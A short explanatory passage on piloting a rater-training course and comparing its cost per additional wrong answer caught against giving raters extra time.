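A small pilot can show whether a training course is likely to be the right remedy. In the pilot, the company gives the same mix of right answers and convincing wrong ones to three groups: ordinary raters with the usual six minutes, ordinary raters with 20 minutes, and subject experts with six minutes.

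If the extra time helps a lot, raters probably know how to check an answer but normally run out of time. If only the experts do well, the others probably lack knowledge that a half-day course can't supply. If neither change helps, the sources may not contain what raters need, or the answer key may be wrong. A course is most likely to help when raters have enough time but miss mistakes until someone tells them which claim to check.

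The team can also estimate the training cost per additional error caught. Suppose the company judges 100,000 answers a month, of which 10,000 are wrong. Training all 280 raters at $200 each costs $56,000. If false approval falls by 10 percentage points for three months, and raters still take six minutes per answer, they catch 3,000 more errors at about $19 each.

At $30 an hour, doubling the time for every answer would cost $300,000 a month. If that lowered false approval by 20 points, each additional error caught would cost $150. The company could instead give extra time only to the 10,000 answers that raters are least sure about. If 3,000 of these are wrong and false approval on them falls by 20 points, the extra time catches 600 more errors at $50 each.

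On these figures, the course is the better investment if it achieves the full 10-point fall. If the fall is only one point, each extra error caught costs about $187, and the company would do better to spend the money on more time for the doubtful answers.
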